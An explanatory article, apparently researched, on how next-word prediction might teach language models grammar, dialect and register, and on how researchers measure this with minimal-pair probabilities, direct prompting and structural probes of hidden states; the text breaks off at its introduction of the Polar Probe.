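# Do language models learn grammars, dialects and registers from raw text, and how is it measured?

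## What would it mean for a model to learn a grammar, a dialect or a register from raw text?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network, a very large mathematical function, to better predict the words in billions of pages of writing. The pages have no notes on sentence structure and no labels marking a passage as Scottish or as part of a contract. Yet the finished models write grammatical English, and when they continue a contract or a chat, they keep to its style. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about what such models have learned, partly because they use "learned" to mean different things.

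### Next-word prediction

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes its training as a loop. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for each candidate next word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, then changes the network's internal numbers slightly so that the same context would produce a smaller error. The units are actually tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Chat assistants are base models trained further to follow instructions, so testing what a model can learn from raw text alone requires a base model.

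Word-by-word predictions also yield a probability for a whole sentence, the string probability. It is the product of the separate predictions:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

These products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. Training lowers the average surprisal of the training text, so it favours any regularity that reduces surprisal by even a fraction of a bit, if that regularity occurs often enough.

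Between the input and the prediction lie the layers, a series of processing steps. At each word the model holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer updates the list by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention brings in information from earlier words, and the feed-forward part works on each position by itself. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines models including one with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers for every word it processes. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers. If a model separates dialects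 or registers when it predicts, the separation must be present somewhere in them, because the model computes its prediction from them.

### Grammar, dialect, register and style

A grammar is the system of rules by which speakers put words together. In Standard American English, the variety that most US schools and publishers treat as the norm, a verb agrees with its subject. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" follows this rule because "are" agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Using "is" instead would break the rule.

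Whether a sentence is grammatical is a separate matter from how likely it is. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People rarely write about several moons. Linguists face a similar difficulty when they ask speakers to rate sentences, because the ratings measure acceptability, or how good a sentence sounds, which depends on plausibility as well as grammar.

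"Variety" is the broad term for any kind of language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety as a population of texts that share some outside circumstance. For a dialect, that circumstance is the social background of the people who produce the texts. For example, "The car needs washed" is a dialect sentence common in Pittsburgh, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Speakers of other dialects would say "needs to be washed". *Placing the "Needs Washed" Construction in a Broader Settler Colonial Context* (Duncan, 2025) found that sizable minorities of Australians, Canadians and New Zealanders also accept the construction, which means it has spread further than linguists used to think.

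A register is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. "The tenant shall remit payment on the first of each month" belongs in a lease and "rent's due on the 1st btw" in a chat message, though the same landlord may write both. In linguistics, style means the language habits of a person or group, as Yang and Carpuat (2025) explain in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*. A columnist's habit of opening every other paragraph with "Now," is an example. Language technologists use the word more loosely, for formality and even for positive or negative sentiment. Yang and Carpuat object that formality is closer to register and that sentiment is arguably a matter of content, so an experiment on "style" may actually concern one of those instead.

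None of these borders is sharp, because varieties contain smaller varieties and blend into similar ones. Grieve and colleagues point out that even one person's language can count as a dialect, which is roughly the level at which dialect and style overlap.

"Grammatical" always means grammatical in some variety. "The car needs washed" is ungrammatical in Standard American English but grammatical in the dialects that have the construction. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *What is grammar?* gives the example "There are a lot of people studying Chinese anymore", which is ungrammatical in Standard American English but fine in the home region of the page's author. African American English, which has its own rules, uses "He be driving" to describe what someone habitually does. The question of whether a model has learned English grammar therefore needs to specify a variety. A model that gave "needs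 washed" a very low probability everywhere would have learned the standard grammar but not the dialect's. A model that gave it the same middling probability in a Pittsburgh sports forum and in a national newspaper would have failed to distinguish the two.

### Why prediction rewards telling varieties apart

Training text is a mixture of registers. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens in each register of a large collection of English web text, using labels from an automatic classifier. The collection holds roughly 695 billion tokens of informational description such as wikis, 545 billion of narrative such as news and blogs, 314 billion from discussion forums, 32 billion of interviews and speeches, and 20 billion of lyrics and poems.

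Dialects are far rarer in training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 training collections for African American English. The share of documents its classifier picked out ranged from 0.0009% in a collection filtered for educational content to 0.18% in a lightly filtered one. Native speakers who checked a sample found no features of the variety in many of the documents, so even these shares may be too high. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott complains that developers seldom describe the mix of language varieties in their training data.

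Suppose that each text comes from one of several sources, and call the source c. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, write the probability of a text as a weighted sum:

P(text) = Σ P(c) × P(text | c), summed over all sources c

The best possible prediction of the next word is then an average of each source's prediction, weighted by how probable that source is given the words so far. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) had already argued similarly in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model has to infer something hidden about the whole document to continue it coherently.

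Invented numbers make the reward visible. Say that variety A makes up 10% of the training text, and that a phrase just read is 20 times likelier in A than elsewhere. By Bayes' rule the odds on A go from 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, to 20 times that, or 2.22. As a probability, that is a rise from 0.10 to 0.69. Now take a next word that has probability 0.30 in A and 0.01 elsewhere:

- ignoring the phrase: 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039, a surprisal of 4.7 bits
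- using the phrase: 0.69 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.21, a surprisal of 2.3 bits

When the word does come, a reader who has inferred the variety needs about 2.4 fewer bits to encode it than one who has not. When another word comes instead, that reader needs slightly more bits, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others. On average, the inference saves about 0.29 bits each time this situation arises. No one has told the reader that A exists, so the gain comes entirely from the tendency of certain phrases and words to occur together.

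By the same arithmetic, rare varieties are harder to learn. If A made up 0.18% of the text, the same phrase would raise its probability to only about 0.035, and the saving on the next word would fall to less than one bit. Raising the probability of A above 0.9 would take two more clues of the same strength, each independent of the others. Such passages would also appear much less often in training, so training would reward the inference less often.

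Riechers and colleagues tested the idea on small networks. In one experiment, the training sequences came from two sources that differed only in the name after "Mr.", which was "Dursley" in one and "Wonka" in the other. At the first "Mr." in a sequence, the trained network split its probability between the two names. Once a name had appeared, it gave that name a high probability after each later "Mr." They also showed mathematically that any network that reaches the lowest possible prediction error on a mixture of sources must adapt to the source in this way, whatever its internal design.

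How quickly a predictor can identify the source of a text depends on how the possible sources differ. If they use different words, as in the Dursley case, one word is enough. They may also use the same words but allow different sequences, or use the same sequences at different rates. Dialects often differ in which sequences their grammar allows, so a single "needs washed" is strong evidence. Many registers differ in rates, such as how often a writer uses pronouns, and these differences take longer to detect. Riechers and colleagues analyzed this slower case using a large bag of differently biased coins. After ℓ flips of one coin, the avoidable part of the predictor's uncertainty is about 1/(2ℓ), measured with natural logarithms, so halving it takes twice as many flips.

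The argument applies to a predictor at the minimum of its training error, which real models do not reach. It also specifies what good predictions look like, but not how a network produces them. A model could achieve much of the reduction in error through short-range patterns ("after these three words, that word") without representing a variety internally. Such patterns fail in passages where two varieties use the same words for a while and then diverge, because the clue to the variety is now far back in the text. But a transformer can use attention to consult earlier words, so even there the argument does not determine where, or in what form, the network keeps the information.

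### Readable, used and understood

The claim that a model "knows" the difference between legal English and chat can mean three things. The weakest is that someone with access to the model's hidden states can tell from them which kind of text it is processing. A stronger meaning is that the model uses the distinction, so that removing it from the hidden states would make "shall" less probable after "the tenant". The strongest is that the model understands the distinction. A person who understands "shall" in a lease knows that the tenant has taken on a duty, and choosing the right word is at best indirect evidence of that knowledge.

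Experiments by Balcells and colleagues show how much these claims differ. They gave six openly available models long strings of letters such as F, Q and V. Each string came from an artificial source that moves between hidden conditions, each with its own letter probabilities. Because the researchers had built the sources, they could calculate at every letter what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden condition. The models predicted the letters well, but that alone proved little, because on four representative sources the main model was about as accurate as a predictor that remembers only the last four to eleven letters.

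The team then fitted a probe, a simple mapping from hidden states to the ideal beliefs, on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. Across 40 sources, chosen partly because the models could predict them, the best probes recovered between 83% and 99% of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Probes fitted to shuffled beliefs recovered almost none. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the team overwrote the part of the hidden state that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's when the team wrote in the correct belief, but became much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one. Strings of letters are not dialects, so the result is only a reason to look for similar beliefs in models trained on English. It also doesn't show whether models understand text, because the strings have no meaning.

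*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained on next-token prediction keep beliefs about independent processes in separate parts of the hidden state. A model that stored dialect and register this way would need only twenty entries for ten dialects and ten registers, instead of one for each of the hundred combinations. Dialect and register are not fully independent in real text, so experiments are needed to show whether models store them separately.

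### The tests, and what "without supervision" covers

Researchers use four kinds of test. They compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, ideally a minimal pair that differs in one grammatical respect. They examine the model's hidden states, usually by using a probe to predict a property such as dialect. They alter hidden states, by switching off a part or adding to it, and measure how the model's predictions change. And they check what the model writes, for instance whether its continuation of a dialect text follows the rules of that dialect. Probabilities and written output are evidence about the model's behaviour. A probe tests whether information can be recovered from the hidden states, but only altering them tests directly whether the model uses that information.

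People often say that models learn these distinctions "without supervision", which describes the training but seldom the test. Researchers train most probes on labelled examples. The probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, learned from sentences already sorted into grammatical and ungrammatical, and the experimenters then had to check that the probes were not simply picking up string probability. A successful probe shows that hidden states and labels together are enough to separate the two classes, but not that the distinction is prominent among the model's own groupings.

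Clustering comes closer to answering that question. It groups hidden states by similarity, without labels, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match dialects or registers. A mismatch is hard to interpret because differences in topic may outweigh all others. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences also requires no trained classifier, but a person still decides which sentence is correct, and therefore which variety to judge it by.

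The text is less raw than the word suggests. It has no explicit labels for genre or register, as Deas and colleagues note, but web pages contain many accidental clues, such as the heading "Terms of Service" above a page of legal prose. Developers also filter the text before training. Deas and colleagues tried 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep Standard American English than African American English, so filtering changes the mix of varieties before a model learns from it.

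## Can the probabilities a model gives to sentences show that it knows grammar?

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave a reason to doubt that a sentence's probability shows whether it is grammatical. Nobody had any reason to say "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", so both were extremely improbable. Yet English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as a jumble. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, Chomsky predicted that ranking word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English would leave "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

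Chomsky's work helped steer early language technology towards hand-written rules. Language models belong to a rival statistical tradition, which Millière traces to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950 with predicting the next letter of an English text. A hand-written grammar can exclude a string of words, but a language model gives some probability to every string, however garbled. Any evidence of grammar in these probabilities must therefore come from comparing sentences, and sentences differ in probability for many reasons besides grammar.

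### The minimal-pair test

Researchers get around this by comparing two sentences that are alike in almost everything else. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, give the pair "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The test has five steps:

1. Feed the grammatical sentence to the model and note the log probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Add these up to get the log of the string probability.
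3. Do the same for the ungrammatical sentence.
4. Count a win if the grammatical sentence has the higher total.
5. Repeat for many pairs. Accuracy is the share of wins, and guessing would win half.

The words "Victoria finds" add the same amount to both totals, so they cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model then gives "this" a probability of 0.02 and "these" 0.01, and that it gives "book" a probability of 0.01 after "this" but only 0.00001 after "these". The first ending has a probability of 0.0002 and the second 0.0000001, so the grammatical sentence is 2,000 times as probable, a difference of about 11 bits.

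The test suits base models well because it requires no instructions to the model. However, each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by another number below one, so sentences that split into more tokens tend to get lower probabilities regardless of grammar. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses only sentence pairs with equal token counts.

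The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 tests of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 broad areas of English grammar (*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, 2026). A program made the sentences by filling templates with words, so many are grammatical but strange.

Some tests concern agreement, as in the Victoria pair, but others are harder. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) discuss the sentence "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes", which is grammatical, while "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not. The word "ever" needs something like "only" or "not" to govern the part of the sentence it stands in. In the second sentence, "only" governs just the clause about Danielle, and "ever" is outside that clause.

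Linguists have built similar collections for Chinese, Russian, Dutch and other languages. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), for Romanian, covers 50 phenomena with 493 validated pairs. Testing a dialect requires pairs based on that dialect's rules.

### What the scores have been

In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 from 2019 and the much larger Llama-3-70B from 2024 both give the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. Newer models score about the same. White and Arase tested seven base models, including two sizes of the 2026 model Gemma 4, and the seven averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP. Size made little difference either. On new versions of the tests, Llama 3.1 scored 74.9% with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and 75.3% with 70 billion, while the small version of Qwen2.5 scored higher than the large one.

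Faulty test items explain part of the shortfall. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 of the 67 tests. On original BLiMP pairs, the speakers picked the intended sentence at least 97% of the time when they made a choice. But they could not decide in about 15% of cases on eight of the tests, which were chosen because models had trouble with them when the words were rare. These undecided cases are too few to explain most of the models' losses.

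A score of 80% may also overstate what a model has learned, because a much cruder method can solve some pairs. An n-gram model, which only counts short word sequences, could pick "this book" over "these book" because the second almost never occurs. *BLiMPPI* (2026) examined pairs built around words such as "ever" and "any" in several languages. Across 14 models, the best predictor of success on a pair was whether n-grams could solve it, though the difficulty of the grammar also mattered to a lesser extent.

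In their main experiment, White and Arase rebuilt all 67 tests with common, rare and very rare words (those occurring less than once in six million words of English). In the very rare set, 86% of the word combinations they checked, such as a verb with its object, never appeared in a large corpus of American English. The sentences became much less probable, as expected, but accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones. The models' success therefore cannot come mainly from familiar combinations of nouns, verbs and adjectives, although it could still come mainly from familiar patterns of endings and small words such as "these".

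The losses were mostly in tests that depend on knowing a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" takes no object and so cannot form a passive. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one such test. On agreement tests, where the word's ending is enough to decide, the models did about as well as before and sometimes better. People also found the task harder with rare words, and often said they did not know them.

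### A theory of sentence probability

For years researchers justified the minimal-pair test with little more than the intuition that everything except grammar cancels out. Hu and colleagues turned the intuition into a theory. They imagine that a writer first has a message m and then puts it into words, usually following the grammar (g = 1) but occasionally making a slip (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

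P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

P(m) is how often people want to express the message m. P(g | m) is the chance that they express it correctly or incorrectly, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is the chance that they produce the particular string s. A message includes the choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. With this simplification, every message has exactly one correct string.

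For a grammatical sentence, nearly all of the sum comes from a single term, its own message correctly expressed. For an ungrammatical string s′, the correct route contributes nothing, and the probability comes from slips in expressing nearby messages. If ε is the small probability of a slip, and A is a factor that reflects how many different slips were possible and how common the neighbouring messages are, then approximately:

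log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m) and leaves a difference that depends on the slip. This is the theoretical argument for using minimal pairs, and it holds only if both strings are attempts to express the same message.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives these three lower surprisal on average than the other five. But it also tends to give lower surprisal to strings with the singular "moon", which is why the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" gets lower surprisal than "The moons emerge".

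Invented numbers show how a model with a perfectly good grammar could produce this ranking. Say that people write about one moon emerging 1,000 times as often as about several, and that any particular slip happens once in 100 attempts. In relative terms:

- "The moon emerges": 1,000
- "The moon emerge": 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- "The moons emerge": about 1

The model gives the grammatical sentence about one moon 100 times the probability of its ungrammatical version. But the ungrammatical version is still 10 times as probable as the grammatical sentence about several moons, because one moon is such a common subject.

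The example also shows that anyone who builds test pairs has to judge what the ungrammatical string was meant to express, as well as count edits. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven one-error pairs that the eight strings yield. A researcher who used them as a test item would record a failure for GPT-2. But anyone who writes "The moon emerge" most likely has one moon in mind, so the two strings are not attempts at the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" are a similarly bad pair, because "He" is a far more common way to start a sentence than "Cordelia".

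### Testing the theory on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two related models for Chinese.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because the sentences share a message. The correlation was strong in both languages, and it generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. They estimated this similarity with separate models that represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The result is fairly weak support for the theory, because two sentences that share all but one of their words would have correlated probabilities even in a model based only on word frequency.

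The second prediction was that, if the message cancels out within a pair, the drop in log probability from the good sentence to the bad one should correlate with the drop in people's ratings. The team tested this on English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Larger drops in log probability did go with larger drops in rating. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more, as predicted, but the team found no clear sign of this in Chinese.

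The third prediction is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are pooled without regard to pairs, as in Chomsky's list, because their messages then vary freely. The team measured separation by AUC, which here is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one. AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either model with any of five scoring methods, while accuracy on pairs was about 80%. Both figures measure how often the grammatical sentence scores higher, with chance at 50%, so the models do better when a sentence is compared with its own partner than with a random sentence from the pool.

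Raw string probability puts long sentences and rare words at a disadvantage, and some of the five scores correct for this. The best known is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

N is the number of tokens, and P(wₙ) is how common the token is in text generally, regardless of context. A word that occurs once in a million words has a surprisal of about 20 bits by frequency alone. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 4,000 in its context, its surprisal falls to about 12 bits, a reduction of 8 bits. SLOR is the average of these reductions over the sentence, so a word that fits its context no longer lowers the score just because it is rare.

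SLOR and the plain average of the log probabilities did better than the other scores, but neither exceeded the 0.75 limit. Neither corrects for how unlikely a sentence's meaning is. "A glass of cold laptops" scores badly on SLOR even though its words are common and its grammar is fine.

Models almost never write an ungrammatical sentence, yet the probabilities they give to grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlap a lot. Hu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but their formula allows for both. If ungrammatical strings have a total probability of 1%, then 99% of the sentences drawn from the model will be grammatical. The most common ungrammatical strings can still be more probable than an enormous number of grammatical sentences that hardly anyone would write.

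### Must a model manage without a comparison sentence?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical. They argue that a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from people. They also call it a double standard to compare human judgments of single sentences with model scores on pairs. If probability reflects grammaticality, there should be a level of surprisal above which sentences are ungrammatical and below which they are grammatical.

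They looked for such a cut-off in other researchers' published results for 13 models. For each model, they chose the cut-off that classified the most sentences correctly. Even then, accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.61 on both BLiMP and a smaller set of 80 sentences.

Hu and colleagues reply that we should expect this. In the moon example, no cut-off accepts "The moons emerge" and rejects "The moon emerge", although the imagined writer knows the grammar perfectly and seldom slips. Length makes the problem worse, because grammatical sentences can be as long as one likes, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as they grow. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences, so no threshold on raw probability could work for any model.

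A model can therefore lack a cut-off and still have a grammar. Overlapping probabilities don't show that it has a grammar, though, because a model that knew only word frequencies would also produce them. That evidence has to come from the pairs, especially those that simple word counts cannot solve.

A later experiment shows what a win on a pair leaves open. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, wrote 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and gave each one four alternative endings:

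- "cold beer", which is normal but less common
- "water cold", which breaks a rule of word order
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but a peculiar thing to crave
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes no sense

They measured how much each ending raised surprisal over "cold water" in eight models, four of them base models. The ungrammatical "water cold" raised surprisal well above the level of "cold beer", but it didn't stand out from all the grammatical endings, as it should have if surprisal were a specific sign of bad grammar. In seven models, its increase was statistically indistinguishable from that for odd but grammatical endings like "cold tears", and in the eighth those endings raised surprisal more. Nonsensical endings like "cold laptops" raised it most in all eight. The team compares surprisal to a diner's grimace, which shows that something is wrong with the dish but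 not what.

Hu and colleagues' theory can account for these numbers, since people rarely want to say anything about a glass of laptops. But Leivada and colleagues are right that the probabilities don't show which contrasts are grammatical and which are a matter of sense. A model prefers "cold water" to both "cold laptops" and "water cold", and the researcher supplies the distinction by choosing the pairs. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) makes the same point: "It is humans who do the mapping between lower-probability and ungrammaticality".

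A high score on well-made pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is good evidence that a model's predictions respond to the contrasts that grammatical rules create. A single probability per sentence cannot show whether the model also distinguishes grammaticality from likelihood, as a person does who finds Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" absurd but grammatical. The model's hidden states might still represent the two separately, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to look for this distinction.

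### Asking the model outright

A more obvious method is to ask the model directly. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada gave three OpenAI models of the time 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers.

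When Dentella and colleagues asked language models whether sentences were grammatical, only 57% of the answers were correct. The models said yes about three quarters of the time, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also often changed their answer when the same question was repeated. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and more consistent. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar that a speaker has.

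That conclusion assumes that a model that has learned a rule can also answer questions about it. Hu and Levy (2023) tested this assumption in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. One can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. One can also quote the same words in a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

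In the six models that Hu and Levy tested, asking a model a question did not give the same results as measuring its probabilities directly. Direct measurement generally gave results as good as asking, or better, and the two differed more as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical", which could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer a question that uses the word.

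Dentella's sentences give a different result when tested as minimal pairs. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities that two of the same three models gave to the two sentences in each pair. Both models scored at or near the maximum on every type of sentence except one, in which clauses sit inside other clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". People also did badly on that type, getting 47% correct.

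The team also questioned Dentella and colleagues' grammaticality labels. For example, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which had been labeled ungrammatical. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* similarly criticizes a related set of sentences, many of which are either hard to process or contain mistakes that people commonly make. Part of the apparent gap between models and people therefore came from labels that many people disagreed with.

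When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the human participants, the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on Dentella's answer key. Leivada and colleagues were not persuaded, because the test sentences had been online for some time and the newer models might have been trained on them. They also considered the scoring generous, since it accepted one older model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as the answer "C", for "correct".

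More recent tests suggest that how well a model answers the question depends heavily on its size and on its training after the raw text. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that having to understand and answer a question hides what smaller models can do. White and Arase found the same pattern. They asked models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and counted a win when a model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence than for its ungrammatical partner. The table compares these win rates with those from sentence probability alone, averaged over common, rare and very rare words.

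| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/No question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained to follow instructions | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, trained to follow instructions | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The two Gemma base models do equally well when measured by sentence probability, but the smaller one scores barely above chance when asked to judge grammaticality. In the larger Qwen model, asking reveals distinctions that sentence probability doesn't capture, which suggests that the plateau near 80% on BLiMP is partly a limit of the measurement. Hu and Levy's advice to prefer probabilities therefore holds better for small base models than for large ones.

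Instruction training has the largest effect, lowering the larger Gemma model's score from 77% to 59% when measured by sentence probability, although the same model gives the best answers in the table. White and Arase suggest that such training shifts the probabilities of bare sentences towards the format of a dialogue, so they reflect grammar less well. Anyone who measured only sentence probability would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten much of its grammar.

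Even a strong chat model can fail to apply a rule it can explain. Scheinberg and colleagues showed GPT-4o both sentences of a BLiMP pair and asked which was more acceptable. It was nearly perfect on many of the tests, so they focused on the hard ones. On pairs like the one about Danielle's popsicle, GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time. This rose to 99% when the researchers put a short explanation of the rule, written by a language model, before the question. An explanation of an unrelated rule helped much less, so the content of the explanation mattered.

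These answers come from models trained on far more than raw text, including examples of questions and good replies, so they are poor evidence of what next-word prediction teaches by itself. Base models and their probabilities are better evidence, but outsiders cannot always get access to them. In 2023, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of a token of their choice in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

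## Can sentence structure be read from a model's internal states, and when does such a reading count?

A model's hidden states hold far more information than the single probability it gives to a sentence. Since 2019, researchers have trained small systems called probes to recover from these states the trees that linguists draw to show how the words of a sentence fit together. Probes can recover most of the links in ordinary text, but researchers have found it harder to tell how much of that success comes from the model, because a probe can learn things that the model never represented.

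### Sentences as trees

In a dependency tree, every word but one attaches to another word, its head. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the verb "moves" sits at the top, and "mouse" attaches to it as its subject. "Cat" attaches to "mouse", because "by the cat" says which mouse, and "by" and the second "the" attach to "cat". With the first "The", which attaches to "mouse", that makes five links for six words. (Some annotation schemes attach "cat" to "by" instead.)

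The number of links on the path between two words often differs from their distance in the sentence:

| Pair of words | Distance in the sentence | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 4 | 1 |
| mouse, cat | 3 | 1 |
| cat, moves | 1 | 2 |
| by, moves | 3 | 3 |

In "The mice by the cat move", the verb agrees with the farther noun, "mice", as in the sentence about the keys to the cabinet. A model that tracked only neighbouring words would wrongly choose "moves".

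### Turning links into distances

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed the structural probe, a way to look for such trees in hidden states. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, give a recent account of it. The probe is a grid of numbers, B, that converts each hidden state h into a shorter list, typically of 64 numbers. For any two words u and v in a sentence, it predicts a tree distance:

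d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, applies B, squares each resulting number and adds up the squares. Training adjusts B, but not the language model, to bring these sums as close as possible to the true number of links across thousands of sentences that already have trees.

The distance is squared because squared distances can fit any tree perfectly, if each link gets its own direction at right angles to the rest. For example, if "mouse" is at the point (0, 0), "moves" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), the squared distance from "mouse" to each of the others is 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between "moves" and "cat" is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the two links between them in the tree. Ordinary distances could not fit this tree, because "mouse" has a third neighbour, "The", and would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of its neighbours,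 which is impossible for three separate points.

Real predictions are never exact, so a second step turns them into a tree. It joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe predicts a distance of 1.1 between "mouse" and "cat", 1.2 between "mouse" and "moves", and 1.9 between "cat" and "moves". The procedure adds the first two links and skips the third, which gives the correct tree. If the prediction for "cat" and "moves" dropped to 1.0, the procedure would add that link first and skip the one between "mouse" and "moves", so an error in one distance can change the parse.

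The usual score is the share of true links that the recovered tree contains. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted probes to five models on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Probes on the best layers of two base models, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each recovered 78% of the links. BERT scored highest, at 82%. It is an older kind of model that fills in missing words, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap.

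For comparison, the team probed a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. This model had seen which words occur together in a sentence but not in what order, and the probe recovered only 9% of the links from its best layer. A random tree over 20 words would contain about 10% of them. The trees found in the other models therefore depend on what those models learned from word order, and the probe could not supply that information itself.

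### Adding the type and direction of each link

The structural probe measures distance, which is the same in both directions, so it can show that "cat" and "chases" are linked but not whether the cat is chasing or being chased. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds this information with the Polar Probe.

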